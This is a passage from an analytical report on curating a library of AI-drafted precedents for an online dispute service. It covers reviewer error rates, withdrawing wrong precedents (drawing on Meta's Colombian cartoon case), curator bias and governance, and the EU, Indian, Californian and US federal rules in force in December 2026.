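Writing a full decision from scratch may take much longer than three hours. A quicker option is for reviewers to write down their result and the fact that decides it before opening the AI's draft. Comparing these answers with their final ones would show how often reviewers change their minds after reading the draft and, for cases with a known answer, whether those changes are correct.

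#### Two reviewers

The value of a second reviewer depends on whose objection counts. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of wrong candidates and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Right candidates rejected | Library error rate | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21 | 5.3% | 2,600 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 41 | 1.7% | 1,500 |
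| Two reviewers, both must object | 1 | 8.3% | 3,700 |

Compared with using one reviewer, requiring both reviewers to object doubles the workload and makes the library worse. The veterans' board has a similar weakness, because a majority of the team must agree before the judge hears about an error.

Real reviewers are likely to miss some of the same mistakes. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.5 and either one can reject a decision, the library error rate is about 3.6% and there are about 2,000 wrong decisions a year. That is still better than using one reviewer, but it takes 1,500 more hours. The service might therefore use two reviewers only for questions that come up often. The second reviewer should not see what the first one wrote.

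#### Reasons in the reviewer's own words

The Quebec judge noted that people often discover a decision is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. When an AI drafts the decision, the reviewer skips that step. Having the reviewer write the whole decision would remove much of the saving, but a short paragraph explaining why the losing side's best argument fails would restore some of the benefit of writing reasons. If the reviewer cannot write that paragraph, the decision is probably not ready for the precedent library.

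A written paragraph of reasons does not guarantee a careful review, because the reviewer can paraphrase the AI's draft or ask another AI to write the paragraph. The curator should therefore compare these paragraphs with the drafts and ask reviewers about a few of them.

#### Planted errors

The curator can test reviewers with hidden mistakes, as it tests the people who audit the library. If the service adds 40 wrong drafts in a year, reviewing them takes 120 more hours. A reviewer who catches 28 of them has a measured catch rate of 70%, and the true rate is plausibly between 55% and 82%. The estimate is not very precise, but it is enough to easily distinguish this reviewer from one who catches 20%.

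The planted errors must be about as hard to find as real ones. If they are obvious, such as a draft that names the wrong party, reviewers will seem more accurate than they are. The service can take more realistic errors from decisions that were overturned on appeal, or create them by replacing the relevant precedent in a correct draft with one that looks similar but does not apply. Reviewers should know that the service plants errors, and the service must make sure that no planted error reaches the library or a real party.

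#### An argument from the losing side

The Quebec case suggests that the losing party can be more motivated to check an award than the person who signed it. A dispute service could show the losing party the proposed holding and give them a week to point out a wrong fact, a misapplied rule or an irrelevant precedent. The reviewer would then have specific points to investigate.

Many one-time users will not respond, and those who do may argue less well than a company. The service can have a separate AI model write the best case against each draft, so that the reviewer always reads one. But the model can also write a persuasive case against a correct decision. If these arguments lead reviewers to reject more planted errors but also many more correct decisions, the curator will have to weigh the two effects. In the invented service, catching one more wrong candidate is worth about 19 mistaken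 rejections.

### Would human reviewers make the library worse?

Human reviewers have biases too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites evidence that judges treat outsiders differently and let an initial number influence their later estimates. Asylum and immigration judges' decisions vary enormously, even when cases are assigned at random. Judges may also avoid making the same decision several times in a row, so a case may be less likely to be approved after a run of approvals. In an experiment with 167 US federal magistrate judges, reported by Thomson Reuters, the way researchers framed a problem affected the judges' answers.

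AI models may also apply rules more faithfully than human judges do, as Posner and Saran found when they compared the two. A reviewer who overrides a model could therefore replace a consistent application of the rules with a personal preference.

This objection to human review is strong for ordinary decisions, where the rule and the precedents usually determine the answer, but weaker for precedent-setting ones. When a rule is ambiguous and no earlier decision has settled its meaning, even someone following it faithfully has to choose between reasonable interpretations. If a model makes that choice, the choice can contain a bias that the model then repeats in every similar case.

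In some novel disputes, the rule is clear and only the facts are unfamiliar. The reviewer should then have to identify the rule that the AI misapplied before rejecting its decision. A reviewer who has only a general sense that the result is unfair should send the case to a second reviewer.

The service can also limit the influence of one biased reviewer by letting reviewers reject a candidate precedent on their own but requiring a colleague's agreement to replace it with the opposite holding. Rejections alone can still skew the library. If reviewers reject 20% of the decisions that favour buyers and 8% of those that favour sellers, either the AI leans towards buyers or the reviewers lean towards sellers. To find out which, the curator can have other people decide a sample of the rejected cases without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's.

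Assigning candidates to reviewers at random also reveals differences between reviewers. If two reviewers each receive 250 candidates and one rejects 10% while the other rejects 25%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The stricter reviewer may be biased or catching more mistakes, and comparing the two reviewers' scores on the planted errors would help to determine which.

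## Correcting and withdrawing precedents

Some wrong precedents will get past any reviewer. In the invented service, a reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong candidates still admits 22 or 23 of them a year. The harm they do depends on how soon the curator notices them and whether anyone corrects the decisions that relied on them.

### The cartoon that Facebook kept removing

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. The post broke no rules, but a reviewer for Meta, Facebook's owner, mistakenly added the image to a "bank" of material linked to criminal organisations. Meta's software compares posts with the images in its banks and can remove every match, including posts already online. It removed the user's post in January 2022.

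The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) is the fullest public account of a stored decision repeating an error. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won, but the image stayed in the bank. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on those users' accounts only after the board took up the case. Meta barred the board from disclosing the total number of removals.

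Meta already had sensible safeguards. Two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank, and software tracked successful appeals and alerted an engineering team at around the time the post came down. A month later, nobody had reviewed the image, and it was unclear whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image that caused the removal in the bank.

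The board asked Meta to recheck banked content when many appeals against it succeed, to set a time limit for removing mistakes, and to publish the banks' error rates. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that suspends banked content for review after a small number of successful appeals. Some teams already pulled such content for possible review within 48 hours, while others were still building their systems. Meta declined to publish the error rates, partly because a later stage of moderation may fix an earlier mistake. The cartoon case weakens that argument, because the cartoon stayed in the bank despite 210 successful appeals.

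By August 2025, Meta had software that detects when banked content increasingly matches permitted posts and prompts teams to review it, according to Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025). Meta still relied on this system in its report on the second half of 2025. The Oversight Board's undated tracker rates the first two recommendations as "Progress reported", a rating below implemented.

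Facebook's banks match copies of an image, whereas an AI that retrieves a precedent can decide that it doesn't fit the case. A wrong precedent may therefore do less damage per case than a wrongly banked image, but it is harder to spot. The same precedent could decide disputes about parcels left in lobbies, porches and shared lockers, and the appeals may not look connected in the way that two hundred appeals about one picture obviously are.

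### Making appeals count against the precedent

A successful appeal should correct the individual case and trigger a check of the precedent. Otherwise the correction never reaches the stored decisions that the AI consults. Akhtar and Freeman describe the same problem in industrial data, where an AI agent may repeat a mistake because the reviewer's correction is in an email that the agent never receives.

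Appeals are much more likely to expose a wrong precedent if whoever hears them decides without it. Suppose losing parties in the invented service appeal against 10% of decisions, whether right or wrong. A wrong precedent leads to about 81 wrong decisions a year, so about 8 of those go to appeal. Of these appeals, 7 or 8 succeed if the AI decides them without the precedent, but only 1 or 2 succeed if it retrieves the precedent again.

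Appeals sometimes succeed against right precedents too, because the AI reverses 5% of correct decisions by mistake. In a library with 25 wrong precedents and 475 right ones, about 40% of successful appeals would involve a wrong one. That is more than enough to justify suspending the precedent. Leaving a wrong precedent in use adds about 76 errors a year, while suspending a right one adds about 4, so suspension is worthwhile whenever the chance that the precedent is wrong exceeds

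4 / (76 + 4) = 5%

One successful appeal is therefore enough to suspend a precedent, provided that the service has time for the reviews. About 210 right precedents would be suspended at least once in a year, and reviewing these and the 25 wrong ones for three hours each would take about 700 hours. Waiting for a second successful appeal would cut the work to about 240 hours, but each wrong precedent would stay in use about seven weeks longer and cause about 10 more errors.

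A large company could exploit this rule by appealing every loss under a precedent it dislikes. With a 5% chance of a mistaken reversal each time, 20 appeals would give it a 64% chance of at least one success. If the party that won an appeal has filed many similar ones, the curator can reduce this risk by having a person confirm the reversal before it suspends the precedent.

### Quarantine and tracing

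Correcting a precedent takes five steps: quarantine it, find the decisions that relied on it, decide those disputes again, mark or delete the entry, and notify the parties.

Quarantine means taking a suspect precedent out of retrieval while someone reviews it. The AI decides new disputes without it, and the service reruns any drafted decisions it has not yet issued. Quarantining a correct precedent for a month adds only about a third of an error, so the curator can quarantine one without being sure it is wrong. But the review needs a deadline, or a busy curator will leave good precedents in quarantine indefinitely.

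The quarantine must also cover every copy. Meta has many banks under different teams, and no single team can apply one fix to all of them. A dispute service might have copies in a backup index, a test version of the software, or a set of guidelines that an AI wrote from the precedent.

Suppose a reviewer confirms after a year that the lobby decision was wrong to accept a courier's scan as proof of delivery. The AI has used that decision as a precedent in 100 cases and got about 81 of them wrong, including about 5 that it would have got wrong without the precedent. The curator has to find those 100 cases among 50,000.

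The curator can easily find the decisions that used a wrong precedent if the software logged which precedents it retrieved for each dispute. Without that log, the curator cannot rely on running the searches again, because the library has changed since and the same dispute may now retrieve a different entry. Searching the archive for similar disputes is a poor substitute. Suppose 100 disputes used the wrong precedent, and the search returns 290 disputes, including 90 of those 100. The curator would miss 10 affected disputes and decide 200 unaffected ones again. Among those 200, the AI would correct about 10 old mistakes and make about 10 new ones, changing the outcome for 20 sets of parties without improving overall accuracy.

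The AI's written reasons may omit a precedent that influenced the result, so the retrieval software should keep its own list of the precedents it supplies. The unsigned design sketch *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)* proposes a log that nobody can edit, containing a hash (a short code computed from the inputs) for each decision. A hash can show that a file has not changed but cannot recreate it, so the service must also keep the evidence and the version of each precedent the AI was given.

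Akhtar and Freeman would apply the same principle to definitions. They propose recording which version of the glossary the AI used, so that if a definition later changes, the record shows which decisions need review. A dispute service could do the same for its rules.

The log should also show which precedents influenced later ones. The lobby decision might have shaped two later precedents, about parcels left at a reception desk and in a shared garage, and each of those may have guided another 100 cases. In that case, the curator should quarantine both and check whether their reasoning holds up without the lobby decision.

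### Deciding the affected disputes again

The AI should decide all 100 disputes again, using the original evidence and the rules that applied at the time. Without a precedent, it would correct about 77 of the 81 wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse about 1 of the 19 right ones, leaving about 5 errors. If the curator first replaces the precedent with a correct one, about 1 error would remain.

Replacing a precedent is much riskier than withdrawing it if the original was right after all. Deciding the old cases again with the opposite precedent would reverse about 80 correct decisions, compared with about 5 if they were decided without any precedent. A second person should therefore approve any replacement before the service applies it to old cases.

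The service should rerun all 100 cases, including those where the AI's written reasons do not mention the precedent. At the design sketch's prices, this would cost between $10 and $1,000. Having a person check the reversals would cost more, but many will raise the same point, so checking a sample may be enough.

### Why an "overruled" label may not work

Once the reviewer confirms that a precedent is wrong, the curator can delete it or mark it as overruled. Deleting it would erase the explanation for every decision that relied on it. It would also let the mistake return, because the next lobby dispute would look like a new question and the same model might give the same wrong answer. Meta moves wrongly banked images to an "ignore" bank, which prevents its software from removing them again. A curator could similarly keep a list of rejected holdings and check each new candidate against it.

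Marking a precedent is useful for record-keeping but unreliable as a warning. Lawyers have long had this problem, because the text of a judgment does not change when a later court overrules it. In the United States, they pay for citation services that flag overruled or criticised cases. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared three of them in *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), using 357 citations that at least one service had labelled negative. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third, and BCite more than two thirds. The sample left out any negative citation that all three services had missed, so the real miss rates could be higher.

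AI may help to find overruled cases. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for AI models, includes a task in which the model decides whether an excerpt from a judgment overrules an earlier decision. A tool that did this well could update a database automatically. It would still miss decisions that contradict a precedent without mentioning it. Such decisions are likely to be common if the AI that made them never retrieved the precedent, and the curator would need the contradiction test to find them.

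*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) sets a related task in which the model reads a judgment and must name the earlier case that the judgment overruled. For example, the correct answer for *Hohn v. United States* (1998) is *House v. Mayo* (1945). A perfect score would not show that a model is safe to use with a library of precedents, because retrieval may give it only the older case, which cannot mention a later ruling.

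The study also shows that case names can be hard to match. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether each answer referred to the same case as the correct one. After comparing its judgements with their own, they had to add examples to its instructions to address common mistakes. A precedent library can avoid this problem by giving every entry a unique number, so that ordinary software can look up its status without a model.

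A model may still follow a precedent that is correctly labeled as overruled. In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced their influence by less than half. A specific label might work better than that general warning, but a service doesn't need to test this on real disputes, because its search software can exclude every overruled entry before the model sees the results.

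A precedent is harder to exclude if only part of it is wrong. The lobby decision might also contain a sound ruling that a buyer has 30 days to report a missing parcel. Storing each ruling as a separate entry lets the curator withdraw the wrong one and keep the other.

#### When the precedent is also in the training data

Removing a decision from a trained model normally requires retraining the model. A developer can reduce this work by training ten smaller models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. Removing a decision then requires retraining only one of the ten, but each model may be less accurate because it learns from only a tenth of the examples.

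One wrong decision usually matters less as a training example than as a stored precedent. It might be one of 1,500 training examples, whereas a retrieved precedent determines the result in 80% of the cases it guides. The larger danger is training the next model on the service's own decisions. If the lobby precedent caused dozens of buyers to lose, the new model would learn the same rule from all of those decisions. The curator should correct or exclude every affected decision before training.

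The curator can check whether a correction worked by having the model decide 20 lobby disputes without any precedents. If it still treats the courier's scan as proof, the mistake comes from its training, its instructions or the wording of the rules. In that case, adding a correct precedent to the store is a quick but partial fix.

### Should the service reopen old cases?

If the service corrects only future decisions, about 77 people are left with a wrong result that it knows how to fix. They lost because of the service's error, and a buyer whose claim failed last month has as good a case as one who complains tomorrow.

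The main argument against reopening is that winners have relied on the result. A seller who won a dispute over a missing parcel had no reason to claim compensation from the courier, and the deadline for doing so may have passed. People also use dispute services partly to end arguments, and would have less reason to use them if any decision could change years later. US federal courts normally leave finished cases closed. Under *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), once the Supreme Court has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule to all cases still open on direct review.

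A service could instead reopen a case only when the loser asks. This respects people who have moved on, but it will miss most of those harmed. If 20% of them respond to a notice, the service will fix about 15 of the 77 wrong decisions. Companies with staff who handle disputes will probably respond more often than buyers, so reopening on request could favor companies even as it corrects a biased precedent. In the cartoon case, users who did not appeal got their posts back only because Meta eventually reversed all the removals.

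For small disputes, the fairest solution may be for the service to pay the losers and let the winners keep their money. At $50 a dispute, correcting the 77 cases would cost $3,850. If the service discovered 25 such precedents a year, it would pay about $96,000, or just under $2 for each of its 50,000 disputes. But every error the curator found would cost the service money, which would give it an incentive to overlook errors. The US veterans' board had a similar conflict when finding errors lowered its reported accuracy. Paying the losers from a separate fund, financed by a fixed charge on each dispute, would weaken the incentive.

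Larger disputes need more caution because the service may be unable to cover the loss, and the winner may have made expensive decisions based on the result. In these cases, it makes more sense to notify both sides, let the loser apply within a fixed period, and consider how the winner has relied on the result.

If the precedent was wrong from the start, the parties who lost because of it have a strong claim to a new decision. If it was reasonable at the time and the rules or circumstances later changed, the service should normally apply the correction only to future cases.

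A notice to the parties should explain what was wrong, whether their result has changed, and what they can do if they disagree. The service also has to undo the indirect effects of the error. Meta, for example, restored users' posts and also reversed the penalties on their accounts. A buyer who lost a lobby dispute may have a failed claim on record, which could make an AI suspect fraud the next time a parcel goes missing.

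### Precedents that go out of date

A correct precedent can become wrong when a rule changes. Suppose the service shortens the time for reporting a fault from 30 days to 14. A precedent for accepting a complaint made on day 20 no longer applies, but one about when the period begins may still be valid. If each entry records the version of the rule it applied, software can list the affected precedents on the day of the change and a person can sort them. The service should keep the outdated ones for a time, because they may still apply to disputes that opened under the old rule. It can limit retrieval to precedents that match the version of the rules in force for each dispute.

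Changes in the world are harder to notice. A precedent that relies heavily on a doorbell video may become unreliable as convincing fakes get easier to make, even though no rule has changed.

Meta has this problem with its lists of symbols linked to hateful groups. The Odal rune, for example, was a letter in an old European alphabet before the Nazis adopted it, and people still use it in innocent contexts. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) reports that Meta updated the largest of its three lists continuously but had never completed a systematic audit of the other two. The board recommended that Meta audit the lists regularly and remove symbols that no longer meet the criteria. Meta said in its report on the second half of 2025 that it was still assessing whether this was feasible.

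An expiry date forces someone to look at an old entry, but if a good precedent expires before anyone has checked it, the AI loses its guidance for no reason. Meta avoids a similar problem for some entries in its "cross-check" programme, which gives certain accounts extra protection against mistaken removals. According to Meta's report on the second half of 2024, software queues those entries for review before they expire so that eligible accounts do not lose their protection. A precedent library could likewise treat the expiry date as a deadline for review.

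How often to review precedents depends on how quickly they go out of date. The table assumes that the invented service has 500 precedents, that each guides the same number of cases and was correct when last reviewed, and that an outdated precedent gives the wrong answer in every case it guides.

| Time between reviews | Reviews a year | Extra errors a year if 2% go stale annually | Extra errors a year if 10% go stale annually |
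|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 2 years | 250 | 800 | 3,900 |
| 5 years | 100 | 2,000 | 8,900 |

The service can do better by reviewing frequently retrieved precedents more often. If 50 precedents account for 90% of retrievals, reviewing those every year and the other 450 every five years takes only 140 reviews a year. At the 2% rate, this schedule would allow about 560 extra errors a year, not many more than reviewing all 500 annually.

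Automatic tests take little effort to run, so they can check precedents between reviews. Every few months, the AI can decide each precedent's original dispute again under the current rules, without seeing the precedent, and send any changed result to a person. These tests will miss changes that the model has no information about, such as a new kind of forgery, so they cannot replace human review.

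#### The cost to predictability

Frequent reviews can make the library less stable without making it more accurate. If reviewers withdraw 5% of the correct precedents each time, five annual reviews will remove about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). In tests by Xiong and colleagues, deletion helped AI agents only when the check behind it was reliable. When a rule is ambiguous, a new reviewer might prefer a different but equally reasonable answer, so the result of the same dispute could change from year to year.

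A reviewer should therefore need a stronger reason to withdraw an established precedent than to reject a new candidate. An error or a relevant change in circumstances would be enough, but a preference for another reading would not. One successful appeal can still be enough to suspend a precedent, because suspension is temporary and the reviewer can restore the precedent.

Announcing an expiry date can also encourage people to time their disputes around it. A seller that dislikes a precedent might delay its cases until the precedent lapses, while a buyer who benefits from it would hurry to file before then. They have less reason to do this if the precedent has a published review date instead and stays in force until the review is complete.

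When the curator changes a reasonable precedent, people need time to adapt. A seller that relied on courier scans may have to arrange signatures or photographs, so the new holding could apply only to orders placed after a certain date. But the curator should immediately withdraw a precedent that was simply wrong, because each month's delay would cause about 6 more errors.

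## Who controls the library and what the law requires

A curator can change the results of thousands of disputes without deciding any of them. When a rule is ambiguous, two contradictory precedents can both be reasonable, and the one the curator admits to the library becomes the service's rule.

Suppose 200 of the invented service's 500 candidates settle ambiguous questions, 100 in favour of buyers and 100 in favour of sellers. A curator who leans towards sellers admits 90 of the decisions that favour sellers and 60 of those that favour buyers. Each question comes up in 100 later cases. Where there is a precedent, the AI follows it 80% of the time, and otherwise it favours each side equally often. Sellers then win 11,200 of the 20,000 cases, compared with 10,000 under an even-handed curator. An accuracy audit would miss this bias because every admitted precedent is a reasonable reading of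 the rules.

A curator can bias the library without meaning to. One who prefers well-documented decisions, for example, will probably admit more that favour sellers, because sellers keep better records.

### Who should be the curator?

The dispute service is well placed to control the library because it knows its own cases and can quarantine a precedent within hours. The American Arbitration Association already has this kind of control over its AI Arbitrator, which its own committee oversees. In *Faster. Better. Smarter*, the association describes looking for another "meaty data set" to train the next version. But a service depends on fees from companies that name it in their contracts and can switch to a competitor, whereas a buyer with one complaint rarely chooses the service. The service also has a reason to overlook its own mistakes, as the US veterans' board did.

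The paying users could run the library instead. They know the trade, and bad precedents hurt them. But if votes were proportional to fees, large sellers could get the rules they want without settling any awkward cases. Equal seats for buyers and sellers would help, but someone with a single $50 dispute is unlikely to join a committee, so consumer groups would have to fill the buyers' seats.

An independent board has no stake in the disputes, but it may depend on the service for money, appointments and information. Meta's Oversight Board exposed the wrongful ban on the cartoon, yet Meta would not let it publish the total number of removals. Board members from one profession may also share blind spots. California's lawmakers recently tried to avoid this in a related setting. The State Bar may approve an outside organisation to handle ethics complaints against certified arbitration and mediation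 firms, but not a voluntary association of attorneys. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) gives avoiding potential bias as the reason.

A public authority can compel a service to hand over records, and courts or voters can hold the authority to account. China's Supreme People's Court plays this role for its case database. But a government may be a party to some disputes or want a particular result for political reasons. A private service with customers in forty countries would also have no obvious authority to answer to.

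No study appears to have compared these arrangements for a precedent library. It seems sensible for the service to handle daily maintenance, including quarantine, while an independent board sets the admission criteria, approves precedents on common questions and hears objections. Board members should have fixed terms, and a fixed charge on each dispute should fund the board so that the service cannot cut the board's budget after an unwelcome decision. A board that cost $100,000 a year would add $2 to each of the invented service's 50,000 disputes.

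### Why curators should not change individual results

The unsigned design sketch bars the governing body from intervening in individual disputes, and there are good reasons to keep this rule. If a curator could reverse a single result, every large customer that lost would have a reason to ask for a reversal, probably in private and without the other side's reply. The one buyer affected may never learn why the result changed, whereas a precedent applies to every similar dispute, so other people can notice it and object. A curator who had reversed a result would also be tempted to admit a precedent that justified the reversal.

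Even with this rule, a curator could help one party by choosing when to withdraw a precedent. Suppose a seller has 30 lobby disputes due for decision on Friday, and the curator quarantines the precedent that counts against the seller on Thursday. To make this harder, the service can hide the list of pending cases from the curator. It can also record how many pending disputes each change affected and whether one party was involved in most of them. If a withdrawal means old cases must be decided again, the AI or a reviewer other than the curator should decide them.

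### What outsiders need to see

Outsiders need four kinds of record to check a curator's work:

| Record | What it helps outsiders check |
|---|---|
| Admission criteria, with the date of each change | Whether the curator applied one standard to both sides |
| Rejected candidates, with reasons | Whether the curator turned away more decisions for one side |
| Reversal rates on appeal, for the whole service and for each precedent | Which precedents may be causing errors |
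| Correction log | How long a wrong precedent stayed in use after the first warning, and whether the service fixed the old cases |

The list of rejected candidates is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, an outsider who saw only the library would count 90 precedents for sellers and 60 for buyers, which could mean that sellers had won more of the novel disputes. The list shows that the curator rejected 10 of the 100 decisions for sellers and 40 of the 100 for buyers, a gap that would almost never arise by chance.

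Publishing these records can conflict with confidentiality, which is one of the main reasons companies choose arbitration. Removing names may not be enough, because anyone in the construction industry could recognise a dispute about the collapsed roof of a new stadium. But confidentiality also hides mistakes, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* warns that it may completely hide the misuse of AI-generated citations in arbitration.

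The parties to a dispute should be able to read any precedent the AI uses against them, since otherwise they cannot argue that their case is different. A decision that is too sensitive to show to later parties therefore doesn't belong in the library. For everything else, the service can publish the holdings and overall statistics, and let an outside auditor read the full files under a duty of confidentiality. The independent board should choose the auditor, who should then choose which files to sample.

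### What the American Arbitration Association has disclosed

Choosing the decisions that train a model gives an organisation much the same power as choosing precedents. In October 2025, Richard Ziegler called on the American Arbitration Association, in a post on an online arbitration forum, to disclose how it had ensured that the AI Arbitrator's training awards were well reasoned, thorough and balanced. Ziegler also noted that using only public awards might skew the data, while using private ones raised the question of whether the association had met its confidentiality obligations.

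Five days later, the forum published answers from Jeffrey Zaino of the American Arbitration Association. He said that experts had labelled the awards and that the training protected confidentiality, but he did not explain how the association had chosen the awards or which side had won them. The version the association published on 13 October gives no selection criteria either.

Practitioners raised the issue again in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, a set of commentaries by Er, Smiley and colleagues (2025). Omer Er argued that arbitration institutions should have to disclose the dataset and that the parties should not be able to waive this duty. Er was concerned that past awards contain biases, which the system could entrench. Daniel Guadalupe gave the example of awards that favour homeowners over contractors.

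Two other contributors, Albert Bates and R. Zachary Torres-Fowler, thought the association had been open about its data and methods. They gave the most specific description of the data, as files from about 1,400 documents-only construction cases over a recent two-year period. They did not say whether these were all the cases of that type in the period. If they were, the association had little opportunity to favour one side through its selection.

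Their account is also relevant to Ziegler's question about quality. They call documents-only awards "skeletal" compared with fully reasoned ones. The association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, instead emphasises training on "actual arbitrator reasoning". Both descriptions could be accurate if the experts who labelled the awards added the missing reasoning.

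In February 2026, Akin Gump reported that the association said it had detected and corrected biases, but the briefing does not identify them. Best Lawyers asks the most useful question: which cases did the association use, and who won them? The association could answer much of this without breaching confidentiality by publishing the period covered, its rule for including cases, and the shares of awards won by owners and by contractors, since none of these would identify anyone.

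### The law in December 2026

Most current rules concern who makes a single decision. Only the European Union's AI Act imposes duties that plausibly cover a private service's whole library.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach the library? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 | Probably |
| India's draft court regulations | Draft | Only if a court runs the library |
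| California's SB 574 | Signed, and probably takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Only when an arbitrator relies on AI-written material from it |
| US Federal Arbitration Act | Enacted in 1925 | No |

#### The European Union

The AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". A recital limits the second category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. The Act does not define alternative dispute resolution, so it is unclear whether the term covers an online marketplace's own complaints process. The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, including one based outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

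The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes an example that closely resembles a precedent library. In it, software extracts facts from repetitive claims, searches a database for similar decisions, and suggests text for the new decision based on their outcomes. The Commission considers this high-risk and would assess the parts together, so a service could not avoid the rules by describing retrieval as a separate search tool. Ordinary keyword searches of a case database are not high-risk. The examples concern courts, but the reasoning should also apply to private services that use AI similarly.

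Human review of the AI's work does not change the classification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines*. The Commission presented the draft guidelines in May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

Article 15 is the part of the Act most directly relevant to precedents. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. A library of the AI's own decisions can create this risk because the system uses past decisions as inputs to new ones.

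Whether the duty covers a searchable store depends on what "learn" means. In the narrow sense, a model learns only when its weights change, and adding a precedent does not change them. In a broader sense, a system learns if its past outputs change how it decides new cases. The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a biased decision can spread through retrieval as well as through training. This reading is most convincing if the service stores its decisions automatically. If a person approves each entry, the service could argue that the curator is changing the system, though that approval would also be one of the safeguards the rule requires. Until a court or regulator settles the question, a service would be wise to assume that the duty applies.

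The service's legal position is clearer if it trains a model on its old decisions. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, guard against relying on it too much, and override its output. A person doesn't have to approve every decision, but the requirement does cover the library to some extent, since someone who could override single decisions but not see or withdraw the precedent behind them would have little control over the system.

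None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private service that launched in 2026 could argue that replacing every precedent in its library does not change its design, and if regulators agreed, it could escape the rules indefinitely.

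The same regulation makes it easier to check for bias. It lets companies that develop or use AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the authority that supervises the market. An equality body could use this power to investigate a library, but a losing party or an academic could not.

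#### India

India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts on 3 June 2026. The 57 regulations would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold the human decision-maker accountable, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog. They would apply to any use of AI in a court's decision-making, so they could cover a court-run library. The blog argues that arbitration should not adopt them wholesale, because a court is a single public institution, whereas in arbitration the lawyers, the arbitrators and the arbitral institution use AI for different purposes.

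In a judgment on 2 July, the same court condemned two company law tribunals for treating invented AI-generated material "as if it were a precedent".

#### California

The governor signed the California bill on AI in arbitration into law on 30 September 2026, after the Senate approved it in January and the Assembly passed an amended version by 75 votes to 0 on 31 August (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The law bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, but sets no specific penalty for doing so.

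The wording is ambiguous when applied to the AI Arbitrator. An arbitrator who accepts the AI draft's assessment of the evidence may have delegated part of the decision, while one who works through the evidence independently probably has not. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that lawmakers later dropped a clause that made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July would also have stopped arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence their decisions. That restriction might have ruled out AI retrieval of precedents, but it is not in the final law.

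Under another clause, an arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record must first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment. This information seems to include precedents that an AI wrote in earlier disputes and AI summaries of human decisions. The parties could then argue that a precedent was wrong or did not apply. However, the rule applies case by case and does not require anyone to correct the library.

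The law may not survive a court challenge. A Senate analysis had already questioned its rules for arbitrators, according to the Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026). David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law, which overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration's fundamental features.

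#### US federal law

The Federal Arbitration Act lets the winner of an arbitration ask a court to confirm the award, which makes it enforceable like a court judgment. It is unclear whether a court can do this when no human made the decision. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that it cannot, because "arbitrator" meant a person when the Act was passed in 1925, and because the Act lets courts cancel awards for corruption, partiality or misconduct, which are human failings. People may agree to obey a computer's decision, as they may a coin toss, but Evans considers the result a matter of contract and not an award.

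Other scholars disagree. Imre Szalai argues that the Act is flexible and respects the parties' choices, so it should cover AI if both sides agree to it. Dimitrios Ioannidis finds nothing in federal law that prohibits AI arbitrators. Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only decisions by a person, but concludes that each state can therefore decide whether to allow automated arbitration.

Evans answers the argument from consent by citing *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for cancelling an award. Evans infers that they cannot widen the meaning of "arbitrator" either. This argument is weaker than the one based on the Act's wording, because the case did not concern who may act as an arbitrator.

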